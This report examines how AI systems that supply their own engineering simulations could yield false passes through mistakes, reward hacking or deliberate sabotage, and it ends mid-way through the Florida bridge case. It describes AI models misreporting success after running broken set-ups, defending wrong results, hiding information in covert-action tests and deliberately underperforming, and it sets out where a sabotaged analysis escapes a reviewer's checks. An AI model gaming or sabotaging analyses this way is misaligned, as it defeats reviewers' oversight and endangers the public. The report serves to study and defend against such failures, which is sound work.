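# Sabotaged simulations and analysis models behind AI-produced engineering designs

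## What is an engineering simulation, and why does it matter that the designer supplies it?

An engineering simulation is a computer calculation that predicts how an object will behave before anyone builds it, such as how far a bridge girder will sag under traffic, how close a pressure vessel will come to bursting, or how hot a processor will run under its cooler. For many designs, this prediction is the main evidence of safety. Nobody tests a finished bridge by loading it until it breaks, so the person who approves it, whether a senior colleague, a client's checker or a building official, relies mostly on the calculation.

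Engineers have long supplied the calculations for their own designs, and software can now do both jobs. AI designers, meaning AI systems that produce an engineering design and the analyses offered to support it, exist at least as working demonstrations. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, gave a team of language-model agents a single photograph of a steel shelf bracket. Within 22 minutes, and for about a dollar, the agents had inferred the dimensions, steel, fixings and load, run the simulations, checked the results against a design code, proposed a thicker bracket and written the report. Siemens engineers presented a similar tool at a congress of NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation. In their example, published by NAFEMS (2025), a copilot infers the loads, supports and material of a jet engine bracket, runs the simulation and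 writes a report that non-experts can use to judge whether the bracket is viable. These readers depend entirely on the supplied analysis, meaning the simulation files, results and report that the designer hands over.

### From a requirement to a verdict

An analysis starts with the requirements: what the part must carry, at what temperatures, for how long, and which limit it must stay within. The engineer turns these into load cases, each a combination of loads that the design must withstand, such as self-weight plus snow. The analyst then simplifies the geometry of the design model by removing details such as bolt threads, small fillets and lettering, which add computing time and rarely change the answer. Some details do affect the answer, so the analyst has to judge which ones to keep.

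The analyst then adds material values and boundary conditions, which are the model's assumptions at its edges, such as a fixed support, an inlet speed or a surface temperature. A mesh divides the part or flow region into small elements or cells, and a few solver settings control how the program reaches its answer. Engineers use the term "set-up" for everything someone chooses before the solver runs, including the simplified geometry and the load cases.

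The solver works through the equations without human input and outputs thousands to billions of numbers. Post-processing turns these into results people can read, such as a highest stress, a table or a coloured picture. Finally, someone compares the result with the limit, often as a utilisation, which is demand divided by capacity. A utilisation above 1 means the design fails the criterion, and the difference between the utilisation and 1 is the margin.

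A machine can check some of these steps far better than others. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) contrasts engineering analysis with programming, where a compiler and a test suite catch many errors. Engineers can check a solver's computation too, but no comparable test exists for the decisions that come before it: how people use the object, where it is held, what loads it and what it is made of. When an AI agent made these decisions for 50 objects, the researchers had no answer key, and agreement between the two panels of language models they used as graders was only slight to fair.

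### What the programs compute

Finite-element analysis (FEA) computes stress, movement or temperature in a solid part. The program divides the part into elements that meet at points called nodes, and assumes that displacement varies simply inside each element. This replaces equations that hold at infinitely many points with a finite system, KU = F, where F is the forces on the nodes, K is the combined stiffness of the elements, and U is the displacements of the nodes, which the solver finds. Strain follows from how the displacement changes across an element, and stress follows from strain through the stiffness of the material. Wilke's bracket, a bent steel bar with arms 125 mm long in the model, used 171,504 nodes. Stress is usually less accurate than displacement because it depends on differences between displacements. Luo and colleagues solved 47 objects by two methods and found a typical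 discrepancy of 5 to 7% in the displacements, but 16 to 19% in a measure that also counts their gradients.

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) computes the flow of a liquid or gas. The program divides the flow region into cells. In each cell, the mass that enters minus the mass that leaves must equal the mass that accumulates, and the same holds for momentum once the forces on the cell are included. The program solves these equations together to find the speed and pressure throughout the region. The engineer uses these to calculate the drag on a body or the pressure drop along a pipe. The analyst has to supply the fluid's density and viscosity, the conditions at inlets, outlets and walls, and, for a flow that changes over time, a starting state. Most industrial flows are turbulent and contain eddies too small for cells of any practical size to capture, so the analyst picks a turbulence model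 to estimate their effect.

Thermal analysis computes temperature by balancing the heat that enters, leaves and is generated in each element. It uses the material's conductivity and the temperature or rate of heat flow that the analyst specifies at the surfaces. For a part that warms up over time, it also needs a density, a heat capacity and a starting temperature. Thermal models are usually linked to other simulations. The air speed in a cooling system comes from CFD, and a hot part expands, so its temperatures become a load in a structural model. Overestimating the fan speed can therefore make the computed stress too low.

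### A beam that fails

A steel beam provides an example simple enough to solve by hand. It spans 6 m between hinged ends, which support it but let it rotate. The design load is 20 kN per metre, which already includes the safety factors on the load. The beam's section modulus, which measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending, is 350 cm³. The steel's yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, is 235 MPa.

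The whole load is 120 kN, so each support pushes up with 60 kN. Bending is worst at midspan. There the moment is the push of one support times its 3 m lever arm, less the 60 kN of load on that half times its own arm of 1.5 m, or 180 − 90 = 90 kNm. The general formula, with w for the load per metre and L for the span, gives the same value:

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm

Dividing the moment by the section modulus W gives the stress at the top and bottom edges of the beam:

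σ = M/W = 90 kNm / 350 cm³ = 257 MPa

The utilisation is 257/235 = 1.09, so the beam fails. Wilke's agents applied the same formula to the bracket to check their simulations, and got 480 MPa for a steel with an assumed yield strength of 200 MPa.

This verdict depends on the criterion as well as on the stress. The beam's requirement is elastic, meaning that no part of the steel may exceed its yield strength. Steel designers also use plastic checks, which let yielding spread through the cross-section, and buckling checks. *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis* (Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new European standard for such design, EN 1993-1-14, ties each check to a suitable type of analysis. An I-shaped beam's calculated bending capacity is typically 10 to 15% higher under a plastic check than under an elastic one, which would be enough for this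 beam to pass. If the requirement doesn't specify the check, the verdict therefore depends on which one is used.

The beam also fails by only a small margin. It would meet the elastic limit if the load were 9% lower, at 18.3 kN/m, or if the span were 4% shorter. Whoever sets up the model can make up that difference in many ways. Modelling the hinged ends as clamped is more than enough, and the solver then gives the correct answer for a clamped beam instead of the real one.

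A reviewer with the drawing could catch this in a few minutes, because the formula is in standard textbooks. No formula is as accurate for a nozzle on a pressure vessel or a finned heat sink in a stream of air. For such parts, the reviewer normally sees the simulation's set-up only through the designer's files, and a summary report may show only a picture of the mesh, a list of loads and a sentence on the supports. Small choices in the set-up can change the result substantially. In Wilke's bracket, three ways of modelling the screws gave computed deflections ranging from 6.6 to 11.2 mm.

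### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

Engineers ask two questions when deciding whether to trust a simulation. Verification checks whether the computer solved the equations correctly, and validation checks whether the equations describe the real object. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet by NAFEMS and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* has one standard for solid mechanics and another for fluid flow and heat transfer.

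Software developers do part of the verification by testing their code against problems with known solutions. The analyst is responsible for the mesh. Any finite mesh or time step leaves a discretization error, the difference between the computed result and the exact solution of the same equations. Analysts estimate this error by solving again on finer meshes and seeing how much the result changes. According to the leaflet, the lack of such a study is often the largest omission in the verification of solid mechanics. Validation needs physical tests, and supports are again a difficulty because no laboratory can build the perfectly clamped end that a model can easily specify.

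The beam with wrongly clamped ends shows why neither check can replace the other. An analyst can refine its mesh until the discretization error is negligible, and the model will still describe a different beam from the one to be built. Usage of the term "verification" varies, however. According to Dunai and colleagues, the European standard includes unsuitable loads and supports among the errors to look for during verification, so a statement that someone "verified" a model may or may not cover them.

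NAFEMS and ASME also recommend hiding test results from the modellers until the simulation is complete, because people tend to tune a model towards an answer they already know. This safeguard isn't available to anyone who analyses their own design, because they know from the start that the utilisation must be below 1.

EN 1993-1-14 does require the designer to prove that a numerical model is appropriate if its utilisation differs from that of the traditional method by more than 15 to 20%. This threshold is too coarse for the beam, where a change of less than 10% takes the utilisation from 1.09 to 0.99. The requirement is also new. The British edition, *Eurocode 3* (2025), serves for now to prepare for the transition, and the older generation of codes still applies to construction in the UK.

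### Mistake, exploitation and sabotage

Suppose that a reviewer opens the supplied analysis of the beam and finds clamped ends. The AI designer may have made an honest mistake, such as misreading the drawing or following a habit from other models. Honest mistakes can make a sound beam fail the analysis as well as make a weak one pass. False failures tend to get noticed more than false passes, because somebody has to pay for a heavier beam. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes as tractable because, with no adversary involved, standard practice such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) kept the set-up entirely out of their agent's control, because weaker models had accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and then reported success.

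Exploitation means using a loose criterion to get a pass. Researchers who train AI systems call this reward hacking, which *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) defines as exploiting weaknesses in how the reward is specified instead of solving the intended task. An AI designer told to deliver a utilisation below 1, but told nothing about the supports, might try several kinds of support and keep the one that passes, without necessarily meaning to deceive anyone.

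Starostina and colleagues encountered a mild form of this when an AI model was redesigning a stent, a metal scaffold that holds a blood vessel open and shortens slightly as it expands. Their original is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. A 41 mm stent that shortened by the same 1.33 mm would score 3.2% without being any better. In early trials, a model told that the part was a stent lengthened it in two of three answers. There is no evidence that the model did this to lower the percentage, but the researchers set the limit in millimetres, which works whatever the reason.

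Sabotage is deliberately making an analysis misleading. In this case the AI designer has the information that the ends are hinged and the beam fails, but clamps the ends in the model so that the reviewer will approve the beam. The beam would bend just as far if the error were accidental, but routine checks would have a fair chance of catching it. A saboteur can place the flaw where those checks do not reach, and even people who know that sabotage is possible can miss it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with AI assistance and 90 minutes per case had trouble telling sabotaged research from honest work. After a mistake the reviewer corrects the file, and after exploitation someone tightens the requirement, but one proven act of sabotage makes every other analysis by that designer suspect.

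### Three routes to a false pass

Whatever its cause, a false pass can come from the physical assumptions, the numerical settings or the reporting. The physical assumptions are the loads, supports, material values and simplified geometry, which the reviewer checks against the drawings and requirements. The numerical settings include the mesh, the time step and when the solver stops. A coarse mesh can hide a stress peak that a second run on a finer mesh reveals. Even when the solution is correct, the reporting can be misleading, for example if it quotes the stress at a place where it is low. A reviewer can catch this by opening the raw results.

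Independent re-derivation would deal with all of these at once. It means building and solving a new model from the drawings and requirements, without using the supplied analysis. This takes two lines of arithmetic for the beam, but it is slow for a real part. Wilke estimates that the 22-minute bracket analysis would take two to four days to do manually. If AI designers produce analyses in minutes and human reviewers need days to redo each one, the whole process will move only as fast as review. Giving the second analysis to another AI system would save time but might repeat the first one's errors. Wilke acknowledges this difficulty for the bracket, where the agents that checked the work ran on the same language model as the agents that did it, and holds that a professional engineer must sign off the result. The central question about AI-produced designs is what that engineer has to do before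 signing, and whether anything short of redoing the analysis is enough.

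## What do AI systems do today when they set up their own simulations?

The more modelling choices the AI designer makes, the more an engineer has to check before signing. In research projects, AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) now carry out whole analyses, from the written request to the final number. Commercial products, by contrast, mostly help with single steps and leave the engineer to approve the set-up.

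Synopsys, for example, is adding AI agents to Ansys, its widely used family of simulation programs. Its March release included a Mesh Agent that helps engineers find and repair meshing failures, labelled as available for exploratory use (Synopsys, 2026). Another agent, which looks for mistakes in the set-up before the solver runs, was still in early trials with customers. According to LeMagIT's French trade-press article *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation*, the company expects to have about a dozen Ansys agents by the end of 2026. Engineers still have to validate the set-up steps, and customers have not yet deployed the agents widely. Ilya Tolchinsky, who leads AI products at Synopsys, describes a long-term aim of autonomous agents that work for long periods and take over most of the set-up. This would open simulation to non-specialists, who are the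 users least able to notice a wrong support.

### Whole analyses on test problems

In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents, not specialized for simulation, on problems with known solutions. On FoamBench, which has 110 flow problems for the open-source CFD program OpenFOAM, the best agent solved 96.4%, compared with 88.2% for a system built for the task. On FEABench, which has 15 problems for the commercial program COMSOL, the best agents solved only five.

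These scores measure different things. FoamBench counts a case as solved only if the computed flow is close to a reference solution. Several of the other benchmarks accept any run that converges, meaning that the solver's successive approximations stop changing much, even though a model of a beam with wrongly clamped ends can also converge. Shi and Zhang regard this reliance on convergence as a general weakness of the field.

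Much of the success on FoamBench also came from trial and error. The best agent solved 71.8% of the cases with two calls to OpenFOAM's tools, usually one to make the mesh and one to run the solver, and needed up to ten calls to reach 96.4%. This kind of repair relies on error messages, but a wrong load or inlet speed doesn't produce one. The agent solved 106 of the 110 cases whether or not it was told to review its own case files before running the solver.

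Errors in geometry can be just as hard to notice. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on four simulations of flow around an obstacle. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 left the obstacle out of the mesh in two cases, and in another it copied the mesh from a similar tutorial without moving the cylinder to the required position. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the agent completed all four. A reviewer can easily see that the obstacle is missing by opening the mesh, but not by reading a table of pressures.

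The pattern is similar in structural analysis, where *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that operates the commercial FEA program Abaqus from start to finish. The agent asks the engineer for missing information, writes a plan, and then builds the model step by step, checking each step before the next. The questions address a problem the researchers saw when they asked a language model to model a cube under compression and gave no further details. It returned a 193-line script that assumed, without asking, a 10 mm steel cube, a fixed base and half a millimetre of compression.

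The full system then attempted six benchmark problems with published answers, three times each, and came within 10% of the answer in 16 of the 18 runs. A more capable language model, standing in for the human engineer, reviewed the work at 134 checkpoints and asked for 27 corrections. All were about engineering matters, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, and none were about operating the software. In one of the two failed runs, the agent reported a stress of the right size with the wrong sign, which turns tension into compression. The agent's own checks and the reviewing model both missed the error. The researchers found it by comparing the stress with the published answer, which would not exist for a new bridge part.

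### The magnesium stent

In their November 2026 stent study, Starostina and colleagues tested how well an AI model can design when people supply the simulation. Expanding the stent with a balloon bends its zigzag struts at their 60 turning points, called crowns. Magnesium alloys tolerate less of the resulting strain than the metals used in permanent stents. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to lower the strain in the crowns. The new design still had to open as wide as the original, without shortening more or using more metal.

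The model wrote design files, which could set about 1650 values, from the width of the struts down to small bumps on the edge of each crown. A separate pipeline built, meshed, simulated and scored each design. The score was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, which only the six worst crowns exceed. The model was limited to 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. After each round it received the strain in every crown, and it could write its own code to examine the full results.

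GPT-6 Astra lowered the score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for US$19 in model fees. Three quarters of the gain came from its first three designs, which it proposed after seeing only the results for the original. Tosca, a commercial program that improves a part by moving the surface of its mesh, lowered the score by 10% from the same start with the same budget and then stopped improving. When Tosca started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had already changed, it reached a score 20% below the original. To see how much of a gain might be chance, the researchers rebuilt and remeshed four designs with a negligible change. The scores moved by at most 0.003, far less than GPT-6 Astra's improvement.

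All of these figures come from a simplified simulation that leaves out crimping, in which a surgeon's tool squeezes the stent onto the balloon before use, and does not track damage to the metal. The researchers therefore had a colleague run one of the agent's designs through a fuller model that he had helped develop for this stent. The agent had not used this model, which includes crimping, repeated bending and damage, and takes 17 to 39 hours per run.

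The design they chose came from earlier sessions, when they were still developing the method. Its strain score, the main goal, was 25% below the original's in the simplified simulation used to create it, but only 14% below in the fuller model, which used a different magnesium alloy. In the fuller model, the most damaged spot also began to fail later and had 63% less damage at full expansion. But this model showed drawbacks that the simplified one could not. The new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, some neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully crimped, and 8.6% of its metal passed the damage threshold, compared with 7.0% in the original. The researchers did not run this check on the 32% design.

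A fresh model is useful here because a design can end up suited to the quirks of the simulation that produced it. In the stent study, three support points stop the simulated stent from drifting, but they also put an artificial load on the crowns next to them. GPT-6 Astra was once given the same numbers with all mention of the physics removed, and it moved a link away from one of the affected crowns. This avoided the artificial load but didn't improve the stent, and it made the stent shorten 66% more. Any designer that works only from the numbers can make the same mistake without intending to deceive.

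### Why people kept control of the set-up

People wrote and checked the material data, supports, contact conditions and meshing rules of the stent simulation before the agent started. They also set the scoring rule and the limits in advance, so nobody could loosen a tolerance after seeing the results. A failed simulation used up part of the budget, so the agent gained nothing by submitting designs that broke the software.

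An experiment in the study's appendix explains this caution. Six models received a task in plain language and had to build everything else themselves, from the solver's input files to the rules for scoring a design. The task was to shape a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled beyond its elastic range, without adding metal or reducing the bar's resisting force. The best answer is a bar of uniform width, so the researchers could tell whether a model's attempt had worked.

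Five of the models produced a study of the actual task in 10 of their 11 combined sessions, and nine of those ten found the uniform bar. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one of its nine sessions. In five sessions it never got the starting design to run, though three of those took place before the researchers fixed a fault in how error messages reached the models. In the other three it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One set-up used an elastic material instead of one that can deform permanently, another gave a pulling force of zero, so that every design would meet the limit on force, and the third gave no strain.

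Five of the six models did well, so the problem may fade as models improve, but a bar with a known best shape is about the easiest case to set up. A reviewer would have seen the same message, that the run had worked, for the good studies and the three bad ones. Opening the raw results exposes all three errors, because a bar stretched beyond its elastic range must show a force and a permanent strain.

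Review by a second AI instance did not reliably help either. In a related test on a single crown, another instance of the same model reviewed the study plan before the first simulation. In one Qwen 3.5 session, the reviewer wrongly objected to the formula for the metal volume. The agent accepted the objection, edited the plan, which was supposed to stay fixed, and left the study.

### Simulations that converged on the wrong physics

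The stent researchers knew their subject well, but *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), a case study from June, describes a researcher trained in electrical engineering who had no background in fluid mechanics or finite elements. The researcher used two AI assistants, GPT and Claude, to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the reactor, methane and hydrogen flow at low pressure through a hot tube, and the methane leaves carbon on a copper foil. The assistants wrote the input files for MOOSE, an open-source program.

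When the researcher asked for the whole model at once, neither assistant produced a simulation that converged. Building it in six stages worked, starting with temperature alone and ending with surface chemistry. Each stage had a numerical test, set in advance, that the researcher checked without relying on the assistant's explanations. Several serious errors still went undetected for a time.

One was in the equation for how the flow carries methane. The gas enters at 300 K and heats up to 1273 K, so its density falls to about a quarter, and the equation has to account for that. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants chose a ready-made version that leaves density out:

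Correct: ∇·(ρuY)   Used: ∇·(uY)

Here ρ is the density, u the velocity and Y the methane's share of the gas by mass. The shorter form is correct for a fluid of constant density, but in this reactor it made methane seem to disappear near the copper foil, which is where the real chemistry would consume it. In another version, in which the flow had almost no effect, the methane fell to 27% of its inlet value. Neither result looked wrong. The check is to rerun the model with the chemistry switched off, because no methane should then disappear. In the corrected model, the difference in methane between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%.

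Another error was a single number. GPT set the inlet speed to 14.6 m/s when it should have been 3.45 m/s. The test at that stage looked at the shape of the flow, requiring the speed at the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, and a flow can pass that test at any speed. The error survived 13 further prompts and carried over into the later stages. A hand calculation is enough to find it. The gas supply is 100.5 cm³ per minute, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the reactor's pressure of 106.6 Pa and the inlet temperature of 300 K the gas takes up far more room, and the tube has a cross-section of 5.07 cm²:

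(100.5/60) × (101,325/106.6) × (300/273) / 5.07 ≈ 345 cm/s

The same calculation at the furnace temperature of 1273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so the wrong value may be the gas's actual speed at that temperature, used in the wrong place.

The hardest error to correct arose in the last stage, when the researcher was working with Claude. Carbon should deposit more slowly as it covers the copper, so the deposition rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), where θ is the share of the surface already covered. The first version left this factor out, and Claude explained the resulting behaviour with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the flow delivers material. After the researcher had the factor added, a later version had the formula for gas density upside down, and the copper was 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast. The solver still converged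 and the mass balance was almost perfect. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with the same argument, then a more detailed version of it, and then a different framing that led to the same conclusion.

A line-by-line audit finally turned up several separate faults, including mixed-up units and a methane concentration typed in as a constant instead of taken from the simulation. A hand estimate was again the quickest warning sign. Dividing the amount of carbon that fits on the surface by the published deposition rate gives a filling time of at least a hundred seconds, and reaction regimes cannot explain the gap between that and half a second. Chiang and He conclude that users should not ask the assistant whether its own equations are complete.

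Giving the assistants a few explicit rules from the literature cut the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. Yet the defence of the 200-fold error occurred in a session with those rules. Similar unfounded defences appeared in three of the four combinations of assistant and guidance.

This is one operator's experience with one reactor, so it cannot show how often such errors occur. The same operator classified the failures, the GPT version changed partway through, and both assistants are older than the model that redesigned the stent. The case does show that a simulation can converge, have a good mass balance and come with a fluent explanation even when its result is badly wrong.

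### Is there evidence of intent?

Nobody has documented an AI system deliberately sabotaging an engineering analysis. Nothing in the graphene study points to deception, and in the Qwen 3.5 sessions the model seems to have been unable to do the task. The evidence on intent comes from other fields, mostly from tests of AI models doing software or research work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and gave them safety research that a hostile model might try to sabotage. It found no sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. The last two often refused to take part in research that they described as concerning, but they did so openly. The institute warns that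 it could have missed a tendency to sabotage research only when a model is very confident of escaping notice. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* cites a 2026 paper by Kirk and colleagues for the same general finding, that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own. It also cites a 2026 OpenAI report for signs that some models deliberately do worse than they can and hide it. Such underperformance is closer to what would worry a reviewer, because an agent that quietly skips a mesh study weakens the analysis without inserting any false number.

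Developers have induced more active deception in tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found covert actions in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Apollo Research reports that special training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, although rare serious cases remained. The researchers built the test situations to bring out such behaviour, so these rates are little guide to how often it occurs in ordinary work. The tests do show that the models could hide relevant facts, and a model that supplies an analysis has plenty of opportunity to do so.

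One view is that sabotage of engineering work remains speculative and that reviewers should spend their time on mistakes that are known to happen. It is hard to see why an AI designer would want a bridge to fail. Its most likely motive for distorting an analysis is to complete the task with a passing result, and clearer requirements and fixed scoring rules, like those in the stent study, prevent much of that. Test results from 2025 also support this view. Anthropic examined OpenAI's models alongside its own, found none egregiously misaligned and was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage, although all behaved in concerning ways in some simulated settings.

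The opposing view is that protection has to be in place before the first case. OpenAI argued in the 2025 work that the potential for harm will grow as models take on longer tasks with real consequences, and that safeguards and testing must grow with it. Its later experience gives this some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained for long-running tasks and failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. An engineering firm has less room to learn from failures in use, because a bridge part approved on a false analysis may stay in service for decades. The lack of known cases is also weak reassurance, because few reviewers look for sabotage and those who do often miss it.

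The disagreement hardly matters for quick checks. Calculating the inlet speed shows that 14.6 m/s is wrong, whether the error was accidental or deliberate. It matters more for checks that take more work, because a reviewer who expects only mistakes can start from the supplied files and look for errors in them. If sabotage is possible, the reviewer also has to confirm that the files produced the reported results, and take the loads, dimensions and material values from a source that the AI designer did not write.

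## How have false or mistaken calculations passed human review before?

Reviewers who expected only mistakes have approved falsified calculations. In November 2005 Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect near Tokyo, admitted falsifying the earthquake calculations for more than 20 buildings, and investigators eventually found almost a hundred. Reviewers have also missed mistakes. In 2018 a new footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed and killed six people. Its designer had seriously underestimated the force on one joint, and an outside firm had reviewed and certified the design.

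### Aneha's earthquake calculations

Aneha ran a small office that calculated how much reinforcing steel a building needs to survive an earthquake. His designs called for too few steel bars, and the bars were too thin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*. Correct calculations would have shown that the buildings failed, so he altered or fabricated the documents to make the buildings appear to pass. An expert committee set up by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) wrote the official inquiry report, *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 報告書* (2006).

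The main test divides the horizontal load a building can resist by the load the law requires it to resist, and the ratio must be at least 1. This ratio is the inverse of utilisation, so 0.5 means a utilisation of 2. By 31 March 2006, the authorities had found falsified calculations for 98 buildings by Aneha and eight by two other designers, plus four buildings with apparent errors. They had finished checking 88 of these 110 buildings, and 75 of the 88 were below the legal minimum. Some of the concrete frames had only 30 to 70% of what the rules required, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Japanese buildings fraudulently designed*.

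The authorities treated a ratio below 0.5 as grounds for banning the use of a building, because such a building might collapse in a fairly strong earthquake ("upper 5" on Japan's intensity scale). They banned the use of 11 blocks of owner-occupied flats and two blocks of rented ones. The owners still had to repay their mortgages, and the company that had sold them the flats was bankrupt.

Aneha told officials that three construction companies had threatened to take their work elsewhere unless he reduced the steel. The head of one company admitted asking for less steel but said he had meant a reduction within the law. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld Aneha's five-year prison sentence (*Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed*, The Japan Times Weekly, 2008). He was convicted of falsifying data for six buildings and giving false testimony to parliament about how he had started falsifying data.

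### Why the inspectors missed it

Before issuing a permit for a building of this kind, the permit office has to confirm that the structural calculations meet the law. A legal change in 1998 allowed private companies, not just local governments, to do this work, and by 2005 they handled about half of it. MLIT counted 29 public authorities and six private agencies that had approved falsified documents.

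The calculations for a ten-storey building can run to 200 or 300 pages. An official at one agency said it was impossible to check them all, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* (2005). A construction official said the private agencies' selling point was speed. Architects could choose which agency checked their work, so a strict agency risked losing customers. eHomes, an agency that had passed several of the buildings, said the falsification was too skilful for its normal screening to catch, but Aneha, who had falsified the calculations, thought an ordinary check would have stopped him.

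The inquiry traced the problem to changes since the permit system began in 1950. At that time, officials often knew more about structural design than the architects whose work they checked. Over the following decades, the methods became more specialised, officials did less design work themselves, and the number of new homes rose from about 270,000 to 1.23 million a year. By 2005, some reviewers did not properly understand what they were supposed to confirm.

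Software made this worse. The ministry approved certain structural programs, and reviewers came to treat an approved program's output as proof that a building met the law, rarely examining the model behind it. The programs also let people with little skill produce a set of calculations that looked complete. Software companies kept fixing bugs after approval, so the version in use could differ from the one the ministry had examined.

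Other people could have caught the falsified calculations. The design firms that hired structural subcontractors submitted them without checking. Some builders had doubts about the drawings but did not raise them. A few buyers paid qualified architects to check the structure of their flats, but the architects also missed the problem, because hardly anyone at the time imagined that a calculation might be forged. "Nobody ever thought engineers would fake the figures," the president of a consultants' association told the Los Angeles Times.

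### What recalculation found

The case came to light when eHomes audited its past approvals. Local authorities then recalculated the strength of the suspect buildings at the ministry's request. They ordered the demolition of 13 of the first 14 buildings that engineers re-examined.

Aneha falsified the calculations for only some of his projects. MLIT's February 2006 count, *特定行政庁に調査を依頼した物件*, covers 204 projects he was involved in. The authorities had found falsification in 97 and none in 88, and the other 19 were unresolved or not relevant. A reviewer who picked one of the 185 resolved projects at random and properly recalculated it would have had a 48% chance of picking one without falsification. With three projects, the chance that all would be free of falsification drops to about 11%. Even a small sample would probably have exposed him years earlier, if somebody had redone the calculations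 instead of reading them.

Recalculation did not always give a clear answer. Some buildings that failed the authorities' calculation later passed when engineers modelled the structure differently or used another method the law allows. MLIT's committee warned that outsiders cannot easily judge a structure without asking the designer what they intended. This complicates independent re-derivation, because two competent engineers can reach different verdicts from the same drawings when a building is near the limit.

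Three apartment buildings in Fukuoka were close to that limit. Shoji Nakamori, former president of the design firm Something, admitted that the firm had supplied falsified data for them, but he denied intending to make the buildings weaker and maintained that the calculation was legitimate. The city had the buildings recalculated. According to The Japan Times Weekly's *Fukuoka firm faked structural data* (2006), two nine-storey buildings were 10% and 15% below the minimum, which corresponds to utilisations of about 1.11 and 1.18. The third was not found to be substandard.

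Shortfalls of this size could have come from a designer who reduced the steel and hid it, or from one who was sure the building was sound and faked the paperwork to save time, so they do not settle what Nakamori intended. The inquiry found at least one case broadly like the second, in which a designer had made the numbers agree on their own judgement, without pressure from a client. Aneha's worst buildings had less than half the required strength, which is much harder to explain as a difference in method.

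Ordinary calculation errors were far more common than dangerous buildings. Researchers from Japan's National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management (NILIM) and outside experts checked and recalculated two samples of other buildings with relatively demanding designs, one of 103 buildings that private agencies had approved and one of 389 buildings, mostly blocks of flats. NILIM reports that only about 1% were not earthquake resistant. But the calculations contained errors for about 24% of the buildings in the first sample and 13% in the second, including some that were strong enough. Most of these errors came from models that did not match the real structure, in matters that the rules had left to the designer's judgement. Because such errors are common, a reviewer who finds a wrong support or stiffness in a supplied analysis needs more evidence before calling it sabotage.

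### Japan's reform

Japan revised its building and architects' laws, and the main changes took effect in 2007. A new procedure called the structural calculation suitability determination added a second review of the calculations to the ordinary permit check. The reform also created a senior licence for structural designers, tightened permit inspections and set up a new software approval system meant to make falsification harder. Many modelling rules had been scattered across notices and commentaries. The government wrote them into the standards, which left less room for the kind of judgement that led to most of the errors found in the surveys.

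NILIM also describes a continuing programme that checks samples of calculation documents, including by recalculation. These checks are closer to what exposed Aneha than a more careful reading would be. Checking samples takes much less work than redoing every analysis, but it may not find a weak building until after people have moved in.

MLIT's committee expected stricter checks to bring longer waits for permits and higher fees, and thought buyers would have to accept this to some extent for the sake of safety. It did not think stricter checks alone would solve the problem. It also criticised some local authorities that had reacted to the scandal by refusing any calculation from a program the ministry had not approved. A program's approval does not guarantee that a designer has used it properly, and neither does a commercial solver's good reputation when an AI designer runs it.

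MLIT blamed the review system itself rather than privatisation, because public offices had made the same mistake. This seems right but incomplete, since the private agencies' dependence on the designers they checked probably made the problem worse. A similar dependence existed in Florida.

### The Florida bridge: four models and one weak joint

The Florida bridge was a concrete truss, a frame of triangles, with a walkway at the bottom and a canopy at the top. A single row of concrete members down the middle connected the two. If one of these members or its joints failed, nothing else could carry the load. By 15 March 2018 only the 53-metre main span had been built, over an eight-lane road. That day it broke at its north end, where a sloping member (number 11) and an upright one (number 12) met the walkway, and fell onto the cars below.

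The sloping member pushed down and outwards on the walkway. At its angle of about 32 degrees, the outward push was 1.6 times the downward one and tended to slide the joint off the end of the walkway. Steel bars across the joint and friction resisted the sliding, and the downward push increased the friction by pressing the surfaces together. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, needed to know the sliding force (the demand) and the resistance to it (the capacity).

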